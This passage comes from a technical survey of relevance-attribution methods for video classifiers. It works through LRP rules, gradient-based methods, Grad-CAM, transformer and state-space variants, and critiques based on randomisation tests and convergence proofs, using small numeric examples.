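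### Rules for raw pixels and pooling layers

Activations after a ReLU can't fall below zero, and the z+ rule relies on that. Pixel values have a known minimum l and maximum h, and the minimum is often negative, because it is common to subtract an average picture from the input. For the first layer, Montavon, Bach and colleagues therefore derived a bounded-pixel rule, which Anders and colleagues used for video. It sets the shares in proportion to

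x_i·w_ik − l·w⁺_ik − h·w⁻_ik,

where w⁻_ik is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. The root search now moves pixels with positive weights towards the minimum and pixels with negative weights towards the maximum.

Suppose the pixels in the example can range from 0 to 4. For h1 the four terms are 1, 2, 3 and −2 + 8 = 6, so its relevance of 4 splits into 0.33, 0.67, 1 and 2. For h2, pixel 2 has the term −2 + 4 = 2 and pixel 3 has 6, so they get 0.5 and 1.5. The pixel totals are 0.33, 1.17, 2.5 and 2, and the frame totals are 1.5 and 4.5.

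Pixel 4 now has the second-highest relevance. It is fairly dark, and a brighter value would have lowered h1, so its darkness counts as evidence for the class. This makes sense for real pictures because a dark silhouette can be as informative as a bright object. If black is stored as zero, the z+ rule would never give a black pixel any relevance. However, a heat map doesn't show whether a pixel received relevance for being bright or dark.

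Pooling layers need their own rule. A max-pooling unit passes on only the largest activation in a small block. The original version of LRP sent all of the unit's relevance to that largest input. The deep Taylor version divides it in proportion to the activations in the block:

R_j = R_k · a_j ÷ Σ a_i

If a pooling block holds activations of 3 and 2.9 and has a relevance of 2, the original rule gives them 2 and 0, while the proportional rule gives them 1.02 and 0.98. Most of C3D's pooling blocks extend over two time steps, so the two activations might come from neighbouring moments. With the original rule, a tiny change in brightness could then move all of the relevance from one moment to the other. The proportional rule prevents this, but it also credits an input that didn't affect the pooling unit's output.

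### Squared gradients

Sensitivity analysis uses only the slopes of the class score, which in the example are 1, 0.5, 2 and −2. The slope for pixel 2 is 0.5 because the pixel raises h1 but lowers h2, which counts half. Squaring the slopes gives 1, 0.25, 4 and 4.

Pixel 4 thus ties with pixel 3 for most sensitive, although LRP with the z+ rule gives it no relevance. A small increase in pixel 4 lowers the score by twice as much, but the map doesn't show that the effect is negative because squaring removes the minus sign. At its present value, pixel 4 takes 2 away from h1, and setting it to zero would raise the score from 6 to 8. The z+ rule counts only inputs that push a unit up, so a relevance of zero here means that the pixel doesn't support the class, not that it has no influence.

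Squared gradients add up to the squared length of the gradient, here 9.25, which is unrelated to the score of 6. Their frame totals of 1.25 and 8 would give frame 2 a share of 86 per cent, compared with 67 per cent under the z+ rule. In the experiment with pairs of digits, sensitivity analysis assigned considerable relevance to the empty border of the picture. Anders and colleagues found its maps of sports clips noisier than the LRP maps.

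### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Multiplying each slope by the pixel's value keeps the sign and restores the sum. The scores become 1, 1, 6 and −2, which add up to 6, and the negative score correctly marks pixel 4 as evidence against the class. Montavon and colleagues explain that the sum is restored because doubling every input to a ReLU network without biases doubles the output, and for any such piecewise linear function, the slopes times the inputs add up to the function's value.

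The weakness of this method is that the slopes of a deep network change abruptly. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes the larger of two numbers. Gradient times input gives all the relevance to the larger number, so the scores swap completely when the other number becomes larger, while LRP shifts relevance gradually from one to the other. When they slid a handwritten digit across the picture, a trained network's class score changed little, but the gradient-based scores jumped. Two video clips that start one frame apart could therefore get quite different maps.

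Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the slope along a path instead of taking it at one point. The path runs in a straight line from a reference input x′, such as a black clip, to the actual clip x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα, with α from 0 to 1

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the class scores for the input and the reference. In the four-pixel network with a black reference, the slopes are constant along the path, so the result equals gradient times input.

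The averaging matters when units switch on along the path. If the reference is black except for pixel 4, which keeps its value of 1, then h1 stays off for the first third of the path, and the scores are 0.67, 0.33, 5 and 0. A grey reference, with every pixel at 1, gives 0, 0.5, 4 and 0. These add up to 4.5, which is the clip's score of 6 minus the grey reference's score of 1.5. Pixels 1 and 4 score 0 because they already equal the reference.

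The choice of reference therefore affects what the scores mean. If the reference repeated the first frame of the clip, only pixels that differ from that frame could receive a score. Computing the integral also takes many steps. Trędowicz and colleagues used 16, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network, whereas LRP needs one of each in total.

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sum | Frame 1 | Frame 2 |
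|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, z+ rule throughout | 0.67 | 1.33 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| LRP, bounded-pixel rule in the first layer | 0.33 | 1.17 | 2.5 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Squared gradient | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 9.25 | 1.25 | 8 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, grey reference | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

All five methods rank frame 2 above frame 1, and none ranks any pixel above pixel 3. They disagree most about pixel 4. Gradient times input and the z+ rule give the same frame totals only because the −2 cancels part of the 6, so the totals don't show that the two methods score the pixels differently.

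### Grad-CAM and its extension to video

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published for still images in 2017, doesn't go all the way back to the pixels. It stops at a late convolutional layer, where the network still has a grid of positions and, at each position, a list of numbers called channels. Write A_k(t,p) for the activation of channel k at time step t and position p of that grid. The method averages the gradient of the class score over all positions of a channel to get the channel's weight α_k, and then computes

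map(t,p) = ReLU(Σ α_k·A_k(t,p)), summed over the channels k.

The last step is to stretch the map to the size of the clip. For a 3D network, the only change from the still-image version is that the grid has a time axis. Grad-CAM doesn't apply to the four-pixel network, which has no such grid because each hidden unit takes input from both frames.

The maps are coarse because C3D's last convolutional layer has only 2 time steps and 7 by 7 positions, or 98 cells for a clip of 200,704 pixels. Each cell corresponds to 8 frames and 16 by 16 pixels. Interpolation turns the two time steps into a smooth curve over 16 frames, but the curve has only two independent values, so it can't show that one particular frame mattered.

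*Saliency Tubes* (2019) describes a method for 3D networks that is closely related to Grad-CAM. The method builds on the older class activation mapping and takes the channel weights directly from the network's final layer instead of computing gradients. It drops channels whose weight for the class is below a threshold, adds up the rest, and enlarges the result in time and space with spline interpolation.

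The examples come from a 3D network that takes 16 frames. In a clip of tai chi, the map was strong during a backward step and a movement of the left hand, but not during the forward step between them. In a clip labelled "open door", the map followed the hand and then the door, and stayed strong where the door had been after it left the picture. *Saliency Tubes* treats this as evidence that the network responds to the area of motion. Stretching a coarse map could also produce such an after-image, and the example doesn't show which explanation is correct. In a clip of stirring, the 3D network responded mainly to the frames with movement, while a second network with 2D filters showed activation in every frame. The contrast is plausible, but it is based on a handful of examples and two networks that differ in more than their filters.

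### Subtracting what other classes share

A relevance map explains why a network chose a particular class only if the map for another class would look different. Gu and colleagues tested this for LRP on three well-known networks for still images. For each picture, they made maps for the three highest-scoring classes and one map for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. The maps were almost identical. For a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the maps for both classes highlighted both animals.

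Their explanation is that relevance can go only to active units and, in max-pooling layers, only to the largest input. The image determines which units these are, so the same pixels receive relevance for every class, in slightly different amounts. The z+ rule worsens the problem by dropping negative weights, a limitation that later work has also analyzed mathematically.

Contrastive LRP removes the common part. It computes one map R for the class of interest and a second map R_dual for its opposite, starting from the same total score, and keeps the positive part of the difference:

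R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_dual)

Gu and colleagues tried two ways to represent the opposite of a class. The first spreads the score evenly over all the other classes. The second flips the signs of the weights into the class's output unit, so that relevance flows to hidden units that count as evidence against the class.

Adding a second class whose score is h1 to the small network illustrates the first version. The second class's relevance starts from the same total of 6, all of which goes to h1 and reaches the pixels as 1, 2, 3 and 0. Subtracting these values from the first class's 0.67, 1.33, 4 and 0 leaves a positive value only for pixel 3, where it is 1. This correctly answers "why the first class rather than the second?", because the two scores differ only through h2, which pixel 3 drives. But the map no longer adds up to the class score, and it omits pixels 1 and 2 although both support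 the first class.

On pictures with several kinds of animal, the contrastive maps picked out the right one. Gu and colleagues also tested the maps on 50,000 pictures by replacing the 9 by 9 pixel patch at each map's peak with average values. In one network, this reduced the correct class's activation by an average of 0.162 with ordinary LRP maps and about 0.21 with contrastive ones. The gain was smaller in another network, from 0.371 to between 0.384 and 0.391, and an older gradient method called guided backpropagation did better than both kinds of LRP there, at 0.448. Gu and colleagues concede that maps for similar classes still look alike, which would be a serious limit for a dataset such as Sports-1M, with its many types of billiards.

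### Rules for transformers

The rules above assume that a unit's weights are the same for every clip, but a transformer computes its attention weights from the clip itself. The output of the attention step is O = A·V, where V holds a value for each patch and A holds the attention weights. The network computes A by comparing two other sets of numbers, the queries and keys, and applying a softmax. Both A and V depend on the input, so relevance could go to either.

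*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main solutions. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance to the values. AttnLRP sends half to the values and half to the attention weights, then passes the attention weights' half through the softmax to the queries and keys.

Suppose a patch attends to a patch in frame 1, with weight 0.75 and value 4, and to one in frame 2, with weight 0.25 and value 8. Its output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 3 + 2 = 5. If its relevance is also 5, CP-LRP assigns 3 and 2 to the two values. AttnLRP assigns them 1.5 and 1, and the remaining 2.5 goes to whatever determined the attention weights. This difference may matter for video if a cue in one frame mainly affects which other frame the network attends to, because CP-LRP would give the cue no credit for that effect.

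You and colleagues compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP on a language model that classifies film reviews. CP-LRP's scores more closely matched the effect of leaving out one word at a time, particularly when they applied it in the middle and late layers, although AttnLRP does better in tests that insert or delete many words. They also proved that AttnLRP's scores can depend on the order in which a network multiplies the same numbers. So there is no agreed rule for attention even in text, where most of the testing has been done.

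Other parts of a transformer need rules too. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers left out the blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention steps. To include them, LRP passes relevance unchanged through each activation function.

In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found that relevance can be lost at a transformer's input. Transformers have no built-in way to represent order, so designers commonly add numbers to each patch that encode its position. Part of the relevance belongs to those numbers, and without it the map no longer adds up to the score. Their rule divides relevance between picture and position in proportion to their values. If an entry is the sum of 3 from the picture and 1 from the position, a relevance of 2 splits into 1.5 and 0.5. They tested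 the method on text and still images. In video, the position includes the time of the frame, so the position numbers might well have substantial relevance in a classifier that distinguishes "left to right" from "right to left". However, their final maps keep only positive contributions, so these don't add up to the score either.

The recent methods made for video transformers are looser adaptations. They go back to work by Hila Chefer and colleagues, who first combined deep Taylor rules with attention, as *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) recounts, and then extended the approach to more kinds of transformer. Elsharkawi, Sait and colleagues (2026), in *SoccerLens*, added a time axis to the later version for models that recognise events in football broadcasts. Their procedure, Chefer-T, works as follows:

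1. In each layer, multiply the attention weights by their gradients with respect to the class score, set negative products to zero and average over the parallel copies of the attention step. Call the result Ā.
2. Keep a table R of how much each patch depends on each other patch of its frame. Start with every patch depending only on itself, and update R to R + Ā·R at each layer.
3. Keep a similar table for each position in the picture, to record how much each frame depends on the others there.
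4. Average the tables from step 3 to get one weight per frame, and multiply each frame's rescaled spatial map by its weight.

The gradients make the map specific to a class, and the frame weights account for time. But the method rescales each frame's map to run from 0 to 1 and divides the frame weights by the largest weight. The result ranks pixels and frames but doesn't divide the class score among them, so a frame's total is not a share of the prediction, as it would be with LRP on C3D.

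*Emoception* (2026) uses a related method on ViViT, a video transformer, to study how a model recognises changes in a player's arousal from footage of a game. Each ViViT patch spans several consecutive frames, and the method copies the patch's score to all of them. Frames that share patches therefore always get the same values, even though the maps appear to score each frame separately.

### Rules for state-space models

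In a state-space model such as VideoMamba, each patch updates the running state h:

h_t = A_t·h_(t−1) + B_t·x_t

y_t = C_t·h_t

Here t is a patch's position in the scan, x_t is the current input and y_t is the output. The model computes A_t, B_t and C_t from the input, and these determine, respectively, what it keeps, adds and reads out at each step.

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, began with gradient times input and checked each component for conservation. It failed in three places, and for each they changed the calculation so that the total came out right:

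- The activation function, x·σ(x), multiplies the input by a factor that depends on the same input. They treat the factor σ(x) as a constant.
- In the running state, the parameters A_t, B_t and C_t also vary with the input. They treat these as constants too, so that each step becomes an ordinary weighted sum.
- A gate multiplies the output of the scan by a second signal computed from the same input, which makes relevance come out twice as large as it should. They treat half of the product as a constant.

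If both signals equal x, the output is x². At x = 3, the output is 9 and the slope is 6, so gradient times input gives 18, twice the output. Halving the part that can vary brings the result back to 9.

The method's scores added up to nearly the model's output on a language model and an image model, while the scores from gradient times input were far off. The remaining error comes from biases, which do not belong to any input. Trędowicz and colleagues later ran the method on VideoMamba. The released code took more than ten seconds per map, but their own implementation of the same rules took well under a second. An alternative that writes out the scan as a full table of attention between patches would have needed about 1.3 terabytes of memory for a 16-frame clip.

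Treating A_t, B_t and C_t as constants has a similar drawback to CP-LRP, because a patch gets no credit for making the model keep or discard something else. *MambaLIFT* (2026), a method for a still-image model, gives this selection a share separate from those for the content and the memory. Like integrated gradients, it explains the change in the class score relative to a reference.

Trędowicz and colleagues fed VideoMamba one clip while fixing some of its internal quantities at their values from another clip. Fixing the gate this way made the model predict the other clip's class for 88 per cent of pairs from Something-Something V2 and 92 per cent from Kinetics-400. Fixing the quantities that control selection did so for at most 2 per cent. Selection seems to carry little information about the class, which supports leaving it out of the map. But with selection fixed this way, the model's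 scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with its normal scores for the first clip, so the prediction does depend on selection. The experiment covered just 40 pairs per dataset and measured only predictions, so it doesn't settle how much the maps would change.

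## Whether the scores depend on what the network learned

An attribution method can use a trained network's weights and still produce maps that hardly depend on them. A map that only traces outlines in the clip, such as a tennis player's, will look sensible whether or not the classifier has been trained. Researchers have studied this problem through mathematical proofs and through experiments that scramble a network's weights to see whether its maps change. They worked mostly with still images, but several of the attribution rules they studied have also been applied to video.

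### Randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and compared the maps from before and after. In the cascading version of the test, they randomised the layers one after another from output to input, computing a new map at each stage. They also randomised single layers and left the others unchanged.

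A separate test trains a network on shuffled labels until it gets more than 95 per cent of the training examples right, which it can do only by memorising them. On new pictures, such a network does no better than guessing. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't reflect what the correctly trained network learned about how pictures relate to labels.

The team randomised Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier and the largest network in the study, in 17 stages. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that part of this result came from a bug in the original code,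 which kept the maps identical even after the early layers had changed. When they ran the test themselves, however, randomising the last layer still made no difference.

In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score remained similar. With the signs kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black reference both multiply gradients by pixel values. A random gradient therefore gives a bright pixel a large score of random sign and a black pixel a score of zero, so the absolute scores still resemble the picture. Drawing such a map without its signs discards the information that depends most on the weights.

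Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. A network with one convolutional layer helps to explain the resemblance. In that network, the slope at a pixel depends only on which of the units around it are active. The pattern of active units is the same across a plain surface and changes at an edge, so edges stand out whatever the filter has learned.

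A method must pass these tests to be useful for studying a learned strategy, but it may still describe the strategy wrongly. The study didn't include the z+ rule, which the sports maps of Anders and colleagues depend on.

### Repeated z+ steps

Sixt and colleagues tested the z+ rule, and it failed. On VGG-16, a 16-layer ImageNet classifier, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures, to compare the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The z+ maps scored very close to 1, while methods without the problem scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one picture, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same.

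Gu and colleagues had noticed the same likeness and attributed it to the active units and pooling choices. They also showed that the higher-order terms missing from the Taylor expansion did not cause it. Sixt and colleagues reject the active-unit explanation because plain gradients pass back through the same units, yet their maps differ between classes. They attribute the likeness to the arithmetic of the z+ rule.

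The relevance scores of one layer form a vector. A z+ step multiplies this vector by a matrix Z, whose entry in row j and column k is the share of unit k's relevance that goes to input j. No share is negative, and each column of Z adds up to one. Passing relevance back through n layers multiplies the starting vector by the product Z1·Z2·…·Zn.

The four-pixel network from the previous section can show what happens to this product. Its hidden units h1 and h2 both had an activation of 4. Suppose that further layers of two units follow. In each, the first unit computes 0.75 times the first unit below plus 0.25 times the second, and the second unit does the reverse. All activations stay at 4, and every layer has the same matrix. With a semicolon between rows, the powers are

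Z = [0.75, 0.25; 0.25, 0.75]

Z² = [0.625, 0.375; 0.375, 0.625]

Z⁴ = [0.531, 0.469; 0.469, 0.531]

Z¹⁰ = [0.5005, 0.4995; 0.4995, 0.5005]

The gap between the two columns halves with every layer, so both columns approach (0.5, 0.5). A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one column has rank one. Such a matrix turns any starting relevance into the same pattern, which can vary only in overall size. Researchers usually rescale a map before drawing it, which removes that difference too.

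The classifier itself may still separate the classes perfectly. Suppose the units after four such layers are u1 and u2, and the scores are 8.5·u1 − 7.5·u2 for class A and 8.5·u2 − 7.5·u1 for class B. Then A works out to exactly h1, and B to exactly h2. If we apply the z+ rule directly to h1, frame 1 gets half of the relevance, and if we apply it to h2, frame 1 gets none. With the extra layers in between, the rule starts class A's relevance at u1 and class B's at u2, because it ignores the negative weights that kept the two classes apart. Frame 1 then gets 27 per cent of the relevance for A and 23 per cent for B. Pixel 1 therefore receives relevance for class B even though it has no effect on that class.

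Sixt and colleagues proved this for non-negative matrices in general. The product approaches rank one if the matrices converge to a limit where no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Each further multiplication replaces them with non-negative combinations of one another, so the cone narrows towards a single line.

The theorem is about an infinite sequence of layers, so its practical importance depends on the speed of convergence. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16, the columns became equal, to within the computer's precision, after seven steps. For trained networks, the team passed two sets of random relevance values down from the last layer and measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. On a network with only six layers, the median cosine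 under the z+ rule came within a millionth of 1.

Rules that pass back negative relevance can avoid this convergence. The columns of [2, −1; −1, 2] also add up to one, but the gap between them triples with every layer. Differences between classes then survive, but so do small accidental ones, and the map tends to be noisy. LRP with separate weights for positive and negative contributions showed this trade-off. It still converged with the common weights of 2 and 1, while with 5 and 4 it converged less on VGG-16 but gave noisier maps. DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method to pass the test. It passes back differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. Without that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

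### Slower convergence in convolutions

In a convolutional layer, most entries of Z are zero, because a unit can pass relevance only to the few positions its filter covers. Suppose a network has 16 time steps and five layers with filters three steps wide. Relevance that starts at step 1 gets no further than step 6, and relevance that starts at step 16 no further than step 11. The columns for these two starting steps have no nonzero entries in common, so they are still at right angles, which is the case the theorem excludes. If each filter covers a single position, relevance never moves between positions, and convergence happens separately at each one.

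Later layers can therefore still affect roughly where the relevance goes, even when they no longer influence the detail. Sixt and colleagues saw this on VGG-16 with a mixed scheme, which uses a signed rule in the final dense layers, where every unit takes input from every unit below, and a rule like z+ in the convolutional layers. Randomising the weights changed these maps mainly by making regions stronger or weaker, with the same fine structure inside them. The scheme didn't prevent convergence across the whole picture in ResNet-50. Its last convolutional layers work on a 7 by 7 grid, and a few filters three positions wide can connect most of it.

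C3D probably converges quickly along the time axis, because its last convolutional layers have only two time steps, so a filter three steps wide covers both, and dense layers follow. If z+ relevance behaves there as it does in VGG-16, the division of relevance between the first and second half of a clip would be much the same for every sport. It would still vary from clip to clip and reflect what the early layers had learned to respond to. That can be enough for some purposes. Sixt and colleagues give the example of finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are informative and there is little conflicting evidence.

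A z+ map that marks the right object may still not depend on the network's answer. Leila Arras and colleagues found that z+ maps picked out the right object when a network answered questions about computer-drawn scenes, and suggested that convergence might dominate only in networks with a very large number of layers. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trained the same type of network and compared the maps for right and wrong answers in 1,000 cases. The maps looked the same. They did change with the question, but this network receives the question alongside the features of the picture, before its final layers. The maps would therefore keep marking the correct object even if someone altered those layers to answer "sphere" for a cube.

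### Root points that can justify any map

Sixt and Landgraf also looked for the fault in deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind the z+ rule. Each step expands the relevance of the layer above around a root point. That relevance is a function of the layer's input, and the next step down uses both its value and its slope, which depends on whether the root point moves when the input does.

Suppose first that the root points stay fixed under small changes of the input. Sixt and Landgraf proved that the whole recursion then collapses to

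R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃),

where x̃ is the root point for the input, ∇f(x) holds the slopes of the class score and ⊙ multiplies the entries pixel by pixel. If the root is black and has no relevance of its own, this is gradient times input. In the four-pixel network, the scores would be 1, 1, 6 and −2 again. Deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to improve on that method.

If the root points may depend on the input, the pixel scores can take almost any value. In the four-pixel network, the relevance of h1 is h1 − r, where r is the root value. With r fixed at 0, the relevance is 4, and raising pixel 3 by one unit raises it by 1. If instead r = 3·(h2 − 4), r is still 0 for this clip because h2 is 4, so the relevance of h1 is still 4. But raising pixel 3 by one unit also raises h2 by 2, so the relevance of h1 now changes by 1 − 3·2 = −5. With a black root for the pixels, the relevance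 that pixel 3 receives through h1 changes from 3 to −15. The factor of 3 in r is arbitrary, and a different factor would give pixel 3 a different relevance.

The theory includes guidance on choosing root points but no principle that selects a single one. In the z+ rule, as in many other cases, the root point changes with the input, because the rule finds it by shrinking the current inputs.

The one firm requirement is that the root must lie in the same linear region as the input, meaning that the slopes don't change on the way from one to the other. Sixt and Landgraf checked this on a small random network with 1,000 inputs. Every rule they tried, including z+, produced some roots outside the region. Some roots had the same output as the input, so the difference between the two points could not explain the output.

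This means the derivation is not a reason to trust z+ maps, though it doesn't show that any particular map is wrong. The rule may still work, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

### Problems with the randomisation tests

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), who include several of LRP's original developers, defend the method by questioning the tests. They compared attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and found that two kinds of test gave conflicting rankings. Guided backpropagation and LRP did badly when the researchers randomised the weights. But when they blurred the most relevant regions of each picture, these methods' maps were clearly better than gradient-based maps at finding regions that mattered to the prediction.

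They give two reasons for distrusting the first ranking. One concerns the similarity measure. For two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2·σ_AB + C) ÷ (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, identical maps give 1 and unrelated maps give about 0.005. A "method" that ignored the network and drew fresh random noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which helps them to pass.

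The other reason is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour in place. If the early layers don't respond to the plain surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, whether trained or random, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank in both cases. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. If the units in one of two equally large groups are at least ten times as active as those in the other, the weaker group has about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more under random weights, according to the theorem of Binder and colleagues. In ResNet-34, many layers also have a bypass that carries the signal around them unchanged. After the team randomised one late layer, the 1,000 class scores were still strongly correlated with the original ones, so the map should not be expected to change much.

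Binder and colleagues concede that changing the weights should change the map, so they accept the test as a pass-or-fail check. They object to using the amount of change to rank the methods that pass. The objection is sound, but people still treat a larger change as a sign of a better map. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents low similarity after randomisation as evidence that its maps show what the model really uses, although noise would also give low similarity.

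Binder and colleagues' reply does not refute the rank-one result. Sixt and colleagues found, without randomising any weights, that z+ maps for different classes were nearly identical and that random relevance values converged as they were propagated back towards the input. Binder and colleagues illustrate how structure survives in VGG-16 with a mixture of rules that allows negative relevance, instead of z+ in every hidden layer. Their argument is more useful to someone who applies LRP with such a mixture than to someone reading the older sports maps.

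### The alignment account

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, accept that these maps change little when the network's weights are randomized, and argue that this is expected. On their account, the z+ rule and guided backpropagation both filter out terms that point away from a layer's input during the backward pass, so what remains tends to line up with the input. They measure this alignment by the cosine of the angle between the map and the picture, each treated as a list of numbers.

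A two-dimensional example shows why. Take eight units whose weight vectors are 45 degrees apart, and an input that points along one of them. Only that unit and its two neighbours are active, and their three vectors add up to a vector that points exactly along the input. A plain gradient adds the vectors with the signs passed down from the layer above. If one neighbour gets a minus sign, the sum points 55 degrees away from the input. Dropping that neighbour from the sum reduces the error to 22.5 degrees. Zheng and colleagues proved that with one hidden layer, very many units and random weights that favour no direction, the filtered map approximates a copy of the input. A second theorem, which assumes weight vectors of equal length at right angles, shows how alignment in one layer improves alignment in the layer below.

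Trained networks satisfy these conditions less well, so their maps differ. In VGG-16 with random weights, the map of a bird photograph resembled the whole photograph. With trained weights, the leaves and branches faded and the edges of the bird remained. Training therefore affects the maps, even if the last layers contribute little to this effect.

Two experiments test this account against its rivals. In the first, Zheng and colleagues deleted most of the weights in the top layers instead of randomising them, and the maps lost much of their content. They take this as evidence against the rank-one explanation, which they read as implying that no change to the top layers would affect the maps. But the theorem of Sixt and colleagues doesn't cover matrices with zero columns or with columns at right angles, and deleting nearly all the weights is likely to produce both, so the experiment doesn't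 decide between the explanations. The second experiment provides stronger evidence. Starting from only the weakest tenth of active units in a high layer gave almost the same map as starting from the strongest tenth, which is hard to reconcile with Binder and colleagues' idea that strongly active units keep the maps stable.

In the alignment account, Zheng and colleagues defend the maps as showing which information from the input the network uses, but concede that the values in a map do not measure how much each pixel mattered. They suggest feeding the map back into the network as if it were a picture, to test whether that information is enough for the decision. In a classifier of small photographs, predictions were more often correct when the information was enough.

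If the values aren't scores, summing them by frame is also questionable. A frame's relevance share might mostly measure how much of its content reaches the active units, so a crowded frame could have a high share but little influence on the predicted class. Comparing the maps with those from an untrained copy of the network gives some idea of how large this effect is, and researchers have done this for sports video.

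### Limits on complete and linear methods

Integrated gradients avoids the rank-one problem but has a limitation of its own. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that people often count as virtues:

- A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a set of reference inputs.
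- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features. The theorems concern what we can infer from such scores about the effects of changing the input, for example whether brightening a pixel by up to 10 per cent would raise the class score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

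Suppose the score depends on one pixel, whose brightness is 1 in the input and 0 in the reference. In model A, the score equals the brightness. In model B, the score rises from 0 to 1.2 at a brightness of 0.8, then falls to 1 at a brightness of 1. By completeness, the pixel's attribution is 1 in both models. Yet brightening the pixel slightly would raise the score in A and, if the decline continues, lower it in B.

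Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, some model has any given attribution value together with any given local behaviour. First, the reference must include values outside the range of changes in question, as a black reference normally does for a bright pixel. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do. If a user then has to decide between two behaviours from the attribution alone, the guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two can't add up to more than one, which is what tossing a coin achieves. The result also holds for groups of features, so adding up the scores of a frame's pixels doesn't avoid it.

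A guarantee of this kind has to hold for every model in the family, including strange ones that training would never produce, so the theorem alone doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues used ten trained networks per dataset to test whether attributions predicted the effect of changing one feature at a time. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance. Simpler methods such as plain gradients could do better on tabular data, but on images every method they tried performed at about chance. Single pixels are a hard test because changing one pixel in a photograph rarely has much effect, and people who read relevance maps usually care about whole regions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against reading individual pixel scores than against reading the broad shape of a map.

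The theorems, as stated, do not cover the z+ rule, because they assume that an attribution depends only on the function a model computes, while the rule's attributions also depend on how the layers are arranged. This does not count in the rule's favour. In the example with the extra layers, frame 1's share dropped from 50 to 27 per cent even though class A's score was the same function of the pixels as h1.

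Most methods still describe a linear model correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that the plain gradient reliably shows whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change in one feature. For larger changes, they recommend specifying the change exactly and then running the model many times on altered inputs. To test whether a tennis classifier needs the racket, for example, one could vary the racket's pixels over a chosen range and record the scores. The result would hold only for the alterations tried, and testing more of them would take more work, but the answer wouldn't depend on a rule for dividing up the score.

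## Where in a clip the relevance falls

A relevance map for one clip can't show whether a classifier favours particular positions in a clip, because the relevance may just follow the action. Averaging over many clips largely removes the effect of when each action happens. If the first or last frames still have more relevance than the rest, the cause may be how people filmed and cut the videos, a strategy the network learned, the network's architecture or the attribution method. Several studies have found such patterns, but identifying the cause is harder.

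Srinivasan, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable human action recognition in compressed domain*, were the first to apply LRP to action recognition. Their classifier used Fisher vectors, like the one that relied on the source tag for horses, and worked on compressed video. Compressed files store much of a video as motion vectors, which describe how each block of the picture has moved relative to another frame. The classifier received these vectors instead of pixels, so a frame could gain relevance only through movement. On HMDB51, a collection of clips in 51 action classes, a few frames often contributed most of the evidence. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the method with a sit-up clip and plot its relevance over time. These results show that relevance can be concentrated in time, but not whether some positions in a clip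 are favoured in general.

### The border effect in sports clips

Anders and colleagues studied position directly. They took clips of 16 consecutive frames from 1,000 Sports-1M test videos, computed LRP maps for C3D and averaged the frames' relevance shares P(t). They then fitted a parabola and a straight line to the averages by least squares:

q(t) = B·t² + C·t + D

l(t) = L·t + A

A positive B means the average share is higher at the ends of the clip than in the middle, a pattern called the border effect. A positive L means later frames have more relevance than earlier ones, called the lookahead effect.

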